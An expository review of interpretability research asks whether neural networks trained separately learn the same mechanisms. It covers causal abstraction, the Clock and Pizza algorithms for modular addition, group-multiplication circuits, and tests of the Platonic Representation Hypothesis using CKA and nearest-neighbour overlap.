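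Comparing two networks' mechanisms requires restricting how a network can be translated into an algorithm, as well as fixing the level. Researchers often test a proposed algorithm through causal abstraction. They use an alignment map to match each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network's activations, then use interchange interventions to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any alignment map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task perfectly.

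The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can lead to any output. The first assumption means that the activations contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute from them what the algorithm would do, then produce activations that make the network give that answer. In that case, the map performs the computation that the test is supposed to detect in the network.

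Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the indirect-object task, they tested a simple algorithm that identifies which of two names is repeated and outputs the other. With a complicated nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models of every size they tried, including two that never learned the task. It even fitted models with random weights perfectly. By this test, a trained network and an untrained one would count as having the same mechanism.

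Two further results suggest how to avoid this. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the fit improved during training in step with the model's performance, and was close to perfect only at the end. When they tested a nonlinear map on names that were not in the map's training data, it failed. A map that has merely memorised the right responses should fail this test, so testing on new inputs is a useful safeguard.

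Linear maps are only a partial solution. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can contribute to solving the task. They could also miss real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that repeat sequences of symbols using clearly nonlinear representations, though no pretrained large language model was known to represent a variable of an algorithm in this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

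Whether two networks appear to share a mechanism also depends on the size of the components compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, with circuits made of single neurons. The coarse circuits were consistent across inputs, but they also looked much the same across unrelated tasks. Finding the same coarse circuit in two networks is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The neuron-level circuits differed between tasks but also varied between inputs within a task, so even a single network can seem to use different mechanisms for the same task.

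The worry is justified for unrestricted descriptions, but some comparisons are still informative. In Sun and Toneva's calibration, sorting and counting showed almost no congruity, and linear maps did not fit an untrained language model well. A claim that two networks share a mechanism can be wrong, and is therefore informative, if researchers fix the level of description and the permitted maps in advance and then test the claim with interventions on new inputs. The conclusion can still depend on the level they choose. Networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) had seemed to use different algorithms, but *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes them by the geometry of their representations and concludes that they all use the same one.

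## Whether networks trained on the same arithmetic learn the same algorithm

Modular addition is the best-understood test of whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 12, this is arithmetic on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. There are only p² possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check a network's answer to every one.

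Small networks often memorise the training examples first and answer the held-out ones correctly only much later, a delay called grokking. By then, each network must contain some general procedure for adding.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this procedure in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Later researchers named it the Clock algorithm. For addition modulo 12, it places each number a on a circle at an angle of 30° × a. To add 8 and 6, it adds their angles, 240° and 180°, to get 420°. This is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

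The network stores each number as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two identities of trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 8 and 6, these give 0.5 and 0.866, the point at 60°. This step requires multiplying coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other.

The network then gives every possible answer c a logit, a score that it converts into a probability:

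Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. With p = 113, the right answer has a logit of 1 and the closest wrong answers have 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their logits. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five circles have equal weight, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

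Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The Clock formula with these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Results were broadly similar for other primes and for networks with more layers.

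### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second way to use the same circle. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The points for 8 and 6 are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0). Their average is (−0.75, −0.433), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.866 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the position of 2.

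Doubling is necessary because the average lies either at half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite. It is at 30° for 2 + 0 and at 210° for 8 + 6. Doubling either angle gives 60°, because the extra half turn becomes a full turn. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the region around that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

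A network can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. It can easily build absolute values from units that set negative values to zero. In one trained network, Zhong and colleagues found 44 such units that together closely approximated the doubled angle for a single circle.

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are opposite each other. The points for 1 and 7 are at 30° and 210°, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. The average of 2 and 8 is the centre too, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. This weakness also appears in the formula for the logits:

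Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 11 + 3 all equal 2. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 in each case, while the Pizza algorithm gives it logits of 1, 0.866 and 0.5 respectively.

### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gives both inputs equal weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy.

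Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network's input layer and compared its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The results were almost identical for each of the network's three main circles.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also measures gradient symmetry, or how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs' representations. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two points, so the responses should be the same. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so the responses should generally differ. Gradient symmetry was 99.37% in the network with constant attention and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention.

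A third measure, distance irrelevance, is how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza algorithm, where the difference determines how far the average is from the centre. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

Losing circles also affected the networks differently. With a single circle, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate overall, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network was 100% accurate with three circles.

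To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mixed constant attention with ordinary attention. They mostly found the Pizza algorithm when the share of ordinary attention was low and the Clock algorithm when it was high, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher share. After several tries with a very wide network, they also got the Pizza algorithm with fully ordinary attention.

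Most of this variation came from changes to the network's design, not from the seed. The two algorithms also do not cover every network. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met a strict criterion for circular representations. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work.

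### From addition to groups

Modular addition is one case of combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that one can carry out in sequence and undo, such as the rotations of a regular polygon or the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two operations, a and b, and output the single operation ab that has the same effect as doing both.

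They proposed an algorithm based on what mathematicians call a representation of a group, which is unrelated to a layer's activations. It assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices of a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is the logit.

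If c is correct, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For rotations, the matrices are 2×2 and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock logit. The Clock algorithm is therefore a special case, with one matrix representation for each frequency.

The reorderings of five objects have seven basic matrix representations, one of which is trivial. The simplest of the other six, the sign representation, assigns 1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used only these two. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and discarding the rest of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%.

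Chughtai and colleagues then trained the same design from 50 seeds. Most networks used two matrix representations, typically these two, but some used more, and which ones they used varied. One of the six representations never appeared. The networks usually learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the others strictly in order of size. Unlike the Clock and Pizza networks, these 50 differed only in their seed. Across seven groups, with four seeds for each of two designs, all the networks seemed to use the general algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

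### A rival explanation of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design on the same task and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

In their account, the neurons instead detect where individual objects end up. Suppose one reordering follows another, and a neuron detects whether object 1 ends up in position 5. The first reordering moves object 1 to some position, say 3, and the second moves the object in some position, say 4, to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when these two intermediate positions are the same.

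The neuron's weights assign a different number to each of the five positions, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first reordering adds the number for the position where it puts object 1, and the second subtracts the number for the position whose object it moves to position 5. The total is zero if the two positions match, and positive or negative otherwise. Neurons set negative totals to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with opposite signs to detect the cases where the first neuron's total is negative. Both neurons output zero only if object 1 ends up in position 5. Testing all 25 combinations of an object and a position identifies the combined reordering.

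All the reorderings that put object 1 in the same position form a coset, and some neurons receive the same input for every member of a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects and 100 on reorderings of six. In over 99.2% of the neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than it did overall. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

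They also tested the account with interventions. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. This fits neurons that detect whether their two inputs cancel. Replacing the step that sets negative values to zero with an absolute value lowered the loss, as expected if all that matters is whether the value is zero.

Much of the evidence for the matrix algorithm is compatible with this account. Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets shared by ab and a possible answer c can produce logits that correlate with the diagonal sums. A close match between a formula and a network's logits therefore did not show how the network computed them.

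### Combining and checking the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The standard representation of the 120 reorderings of five objects assigns each reordering a matrix that acts on four-dimensional space. Each matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors, which are like the corners of a tetrahedron but with one more dimension.

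A neuron's input weight for a reordering depends on where the reordering's matrix moves one of these vectors, measured along a fixed direction. Reorderings that move the vector to the same place get the same weight, so the weights are constant on cosets. Each weight is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of weights with both properties must come from a vector and a fixed direction in this way.

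This also explained why networks learned the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in a suitable set. The smallest such set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

To check how complete an explanation was, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program used the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculated how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's lead exceeded this difference, the real network had to be correct. A good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to test all 14,400 pairs.

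The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained from different random starting weights, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as testing every pair of inputs. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Many of these lacked part of the proposed structure, because the direction that should have been fixed varied from neuron to neuron or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The coset account on its own guaranteed nothing for any network.

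A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction as the original ones. So although these interventions could have refuted the coset account, passing them supported it only weakly.

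All the networks had the neuron-level properties the two earlier groups had described, but only about half combined their neurons in the way Wu and colleagues could explain. Networks that differ only in their random seed can therefore have similar parts without sharing the same complete circuit. The networks in which the fixed direction varied also had a higher loss and larger weights, so some of them may have reached a worse solution.

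### One approximate algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Since 91 = 7 × 13, each number from 0 to 90 has its own combination of remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7, adding modulo 13 and finding the number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

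This doesn't work exactly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each frequency arranges the numbers differently on the circle, and a neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together in the arrangement for its frequency. They call such a group an approximate coset.

The constant-attention network studied by Zhong and colleagues mainly used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The numbers next to 10 are 3 and 17 on the first circle, 30 and 49 on the second, and 6 and 14 on the third. If 10 is the right answer, each circle gives high scores to 10 and its two neighbours there, but only 10 scores highly on all three.

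McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this requires. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosine logits, so that the right answer gets a total of m. With probability at least ρ, its lead over every wrong answer is more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead above 10% of the maximum, four frequencies are enough when n is 59, and eight when n is 5,900. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, written O(log n). The number of frequencies in trained networks followed a logarithmic curve closely as McCracken and colleagues varied the modulus.

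The theory assumes that a neuron in the first layer receives the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on a and one on b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are the phases, which determine where the waves peak. McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The formula fitted the first layer very well. In most settings, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%, although later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that gave exact cosets, as one would expect if they benefit when the modulus has real factors.

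Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable layer to encode the inputs are an exception to the logarithmic rule. They use every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a trainable encoding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

They also accept that networks can implement the abstract algorithm in different ways, including as Clock and Pizza circuits. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a graph of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Their results therefore support a shared abstract algorithm but don't show that the networks compute each step in the same way. They conjecture that networks learn coset or approximate coset circuits for all groups, but did not test the many groups between modular addition and the full set of reorderings.

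### A disc in both networks

In December 2025, some of the same researchers argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock and Pizza networks also share an implementation. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In each network, they took all the first-layer neurons with a particular frequency and plotted their combined inputs for every pair of numbers.

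A Clock network should produce a circle at this stage, because every pair with the same sum should map to the same point on it. A Pizza network should produce a filled disc, because the averages lie at different distances from the centre. Both networks produced a disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variance in each.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain this through the phases of the two waves. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, all the neurons' inputs can be calculated from just two numbers:

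cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb

These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is twice the average used in the Pizza algorithm, so they form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on all four coordinates of the two inputs, which together form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the circle of the Clock algorithm.

They then trained hundreds of networks of four designs. For each neuron, they found the pair of inputs that activated it most strongly, which indicates its phases. They compared the designs using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance between constant and ordinary attention was only 0.02 to 0.03. The fourth design, which places the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, was at least 0.17 away from each of the others and produced a torus.

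Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock and Pizza networks are no longer a counterexample to universality. They also treat the fourth design as the same, because adding a torus's coordinates in pairs turns it into a disc. This is a looser standard of sameness, since the torus keeps information about the separate inputs that the disc loses.

The results in their appendix are less favourable to the claim that the two attention designs are the same. The small difference in phases was statistically significant. On gradient symmetry, one of the measures Zhong and colleagues used, the distance between the two designs was 0.78, described in the appendix as a very strong difference. On distance irrelevance, it was 0.21. The values for individual networks overlapped, so neither measure always separated the two designs, but ordinary attention changed how the networks behaved.

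The appendix also reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a wave in a + b, the kind of term the Clock algorithm computes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention contributing weakly to the calculation. The evidence fits a difference of degree between the networks better than it fits two separate algorithms or one identical algorithm. The disc is strong evidence that the network with ordinary attention does not follow a pure Clock algorithm at this stage. But a shared disc doesn't explain why gradient symmetry was 99% in one of the original networks and 33% in the other.

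### What is settled and what depends on the description

Researchers broadly agree that networks often learn modular addition by arranging numbers on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies. The agreement does not extend to every network, since most of those that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their strict test of circularity.

The choice of frequencies is also known to vary between runs. With a modulus of 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies, because k and 59 − k give mirror images of the same circle. A network that uses three of them has 3,654 possible combinations. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies with a modulus of 113, which allows more than 3.8 million combinations.

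Some of these combinations differ only in how one labels the numbers. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant, modulo 59, preserves all the sums and can turn any one frequency into any other. But it changes all three frequencies together, so 126 combinations remain that no such relabelling can turn into one another. Strong universality therefore fails on this task if frequencies count as features, though the same networks support weak universality if only the use of circles matters.

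Researchers still disagree about whether the Clock and Pizza algorithms are distinct, and they continued to use the distinction in 2026. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with various learning rules (methods of calculating and applying weight updates). Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, and their tests ruled out the Pizza algorithm. This doesn't contradict the finding of a shared disc, because their networks place the two inputs side by side, the design in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus.

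The same experiments show how much circuits can vary within one algorithm. With a standard learning rule, the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons. When Sager and colleagues equalised the size of the learning signal each neuron received, the number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The number varied little between seeds. Circuits spread over more neurons were more robust to losing some of them, while smaller circuits adapted about twice as fast to subtraction.

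The shape of the waves can also vary, in principle. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks constructed from either smooth cosine waves or square waves, which jump between two values, almost surely solve modular addition perfectly as their width grows without limit. The proof does not cover trained networks.

An unsuitable description can also make one algorithm look like two. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a different method from those that add, because their activations contained a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the way researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so one can multiply the numbers by adding their exponents. Ordering the numbers by exponent revealed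 a few clear frequencies in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, and the network turned out to be adding exponents on circles.

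## Whether representations converge as models grow

For networks that only perform addition, researchers can write down candidate algorithms and test each one. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so studies of larger networks often compare representations instead. The best-known claim in this area comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even images in one case and text in another, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, with images and sentences as the shadows.

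Huh and colleagues gave one way to make "a statistical model of reality" precise. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one sentence. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of its representations of a and b becomes

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant

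The ratio in brackets is how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. It is the same for pictures as for sentences, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities between events. But real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and no picture can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accepted that such gaps limit how far the two kinds of network can converge.

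### Two measures of similarity

Two networks may use different axes and different numbers of neurons, so researchers compare how each one arranges the same inputs. Huh and colleagues mainly used nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they listed the k inputs with the closest representations in each network and calculated what share of the k appeared in both lists. The score is the average of this share over all inputs. When one network processes images and the other processes text, an image and its caption count as the same input.

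Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of one network's representations of inputs i and j, after subtracting the network's average representation, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the other network. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. CKA is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional, and rotating a representation or changing its overall scale has no effect on it. If each representation is a single number, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two networks' numbers.

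Suppose three networks place five words along a line as follows. The last two columns compare each network with network A, counting one nearest neighbour per word.

| Network | cat | dog | car | lorry | bus | Neighbour overlap | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in networks A and B, even though the bus is far from everything else in B. Neighbour overlap doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are or how the remaining inputs are arranged. Network C separates animals from vehicles just as A does, and this separation accounts for most of the spread, so CKA between A and C is high. But all three vehicles have a different nearest neighbour in C than in A, which barely affects CKA.

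Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### The original evidence

Their first test compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. They also counted how many of 19 other image tasks each model solved, treating a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another, while those of weak models varied. But the models differed in training data as well as competence, since more than half had learned from various smaller collections of real or synthetic images.

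The second test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Language models with higher overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. However, the overlap reached only 0.16, so an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

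### Whether scale leaves fewer solutions

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence, and one of them amounts to saying that Rashomon sets shrink as models take on more tasks. Let Cᵢ be the set of representations, within a fixed class, that are good enough for task i. The representations that are good enough for N tasks are then

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C_N

Adding a task can remove members from this set but can't add any. The same applies to adding data, if each example counts as a further constraint. This is true by definition, as long as the class of models and the standard for "good enough" stay fixed. But the definition doesn't determine how fast the set shrinks or whether the remaining representations resemble one another, and a new task that requires nothing new of the representation removes no members.

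Making models larger also enlarges the model class, which can then contain many more good solutions, so the argument about tasks doesn't show that a bigger model has a smaller Rashomon set. The other two reasons concern size. One is that if a single best representation exists, larger models are more likely to come close to it, though a defender of the Rashomon view would dispute that there is only one. The other is that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and this tendency is stronger in bigger networks. If so, training would reach a narrower range of solutions even if the number of solutions grew.

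A network can also stretch its representation and undo the change in the next layer, like the deep linear networks described earlier, so no task can fully determine the representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* studies this freedom in a linear network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, two runs from independent random weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1, and more data doesn't make their representations converge. Penalising large weights does, because the penalty favours one way of stretching the representation, up to rotation. Convergence in this network therefore depends on the training procedure, as it did in Ziyin and Chuang's proof, where the noise of SGD produced it. Several predictions in *From Plato to Aristotle* failed on networks that didn't meet the assumptions of its theorems.

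### Scores that rise without any convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. One reason is width, because two unrelated representations with many dimensions will have some similarity by chance when they are compared on a limited number of inputs. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers that each spread their activations evenly over 100 dimensions have an expected CKA of about 0.10, and with 400 dimensions it is about 0.39. Neighbour overlap with k = 10 has a chance level of about 0.01 whatever the width.

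The other reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer models form 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 chance scores will be well above their average.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner. They recalculated all the scores, took the highest, and repeated this many times. The threshold τ is the level that about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and the corrected score is

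(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a further test, they found no agreement on the distances between close neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near which, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is weaker than the original claim, since two models that agreed on all distances would also agree on all neighbours.

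*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October, disputes part of this. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the shuffled maximum tends to come from the layer where the chance level is highest. Suppose the best real match scores 0.5 at a layer with a chance level of 0.1, while another layer has a chance level of 0.4. The correction then subtracts about 0.4 when it should subtract only 0.1. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the comparison used a fixed middle or final layer instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question.

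### Structure and geometry

CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and doesn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a global measure that doesn't use distances. The measure counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. On 204 pairs of vision and language models, this overlap also rose with model size after correction, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.97.

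They then required the distances to match too. Each shared link or neighbour counted for

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two models' distances, after rescaling, and τ here sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a pair whose distances differ by 10% counts for 0.39. At this setting, 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained. At τ = 0.01, only 5.8% and 5.5% did. Any sufficiently strict requirement would lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also faded as the requirement became stricter.

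The spanning tree may capture less global structure than it seems to. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in *From Plato to Aristotle* these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1, which would also explain the high correlation. The result on distances from You et al. doesn't depend on the tree, since it also holds for ordinary neighbours.

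### How fine the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may have little to do with the image. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more inputs. Neighbour overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption with a caption about the same make of car.

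The overlap was stable when k grew with the collection so that it always covered the closest 1%. Under this rule, better language models still matched vision models more closely, but that trend disappeared with k = 10 and a million inputs. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the fall to the measure, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it as the collection grows. That is true, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same finer test. These same-modality comparisons are more relevant to someone who wants to apply an explanation of one language model to another.

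Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models. Newer models that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer matched DINOv2 more closely. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reported that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Even with better captions, they found that vision and language models were still much less similar to each other than models of the same kind were to one another. Koepke and colleagues found little further gain from captions beyond 100 to 250 words per image.

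### What the models might share

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes an explanation for why neighbours match better across models than distances do. Each object has a few attributes, and a model represents the object roughly as a sum of one direction per attribute. An object's attributes are facts about the world, so they should be the same for every model, but the directions and their strengths depend on the model. Two objects that share many attributes will then be close together in any good model, though the exact distances will vary.

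To test this, they trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on 30 sets of representations from vision, language and combined models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse codes than between the original activations, especially for models of different kinds. Some of this gain may come from their having discarded entries active on more than 10% of inputs. Subtracting each model's average activation also raised the overlap for all pairs.

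Bangachev and colleagues also predicted that models would agree more on things they had seen more often. Among common English words, overlap fell as words became rarer, and the drop was roughly proportional to 1/√frequency, the rate at which the error of an average grows as the sample shrinks. The pattern held among single-token words and within a single part of speech. It fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that language models trained from different seeds agree most on common words. Bangachev and colleagues' models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how much representations of rare words still differ between much larger models.

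### From similar representations to similar mechanisms

Even identical representations don't guarantee the same mechanism. In the earlier example with two measurements of height, every model receives x₁ and x₂ and predicts w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂. If we treat the pair (x₁, x₂) as the representation, the models with w = 0 and w = 2 have a CKA and a neighbour overlap of exactly 1, even though the first ignores x₁ and the second doubles it. Networks with the same mechanism can also have different representations, when they differ only in how they stretch them. This is why Sun and Toneva's Congruity compares representations only after altering components that don't affect the task.

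In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for such a gap between representation and computation in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as evidence that the models encode questions in similar ways but work out the answers differently.

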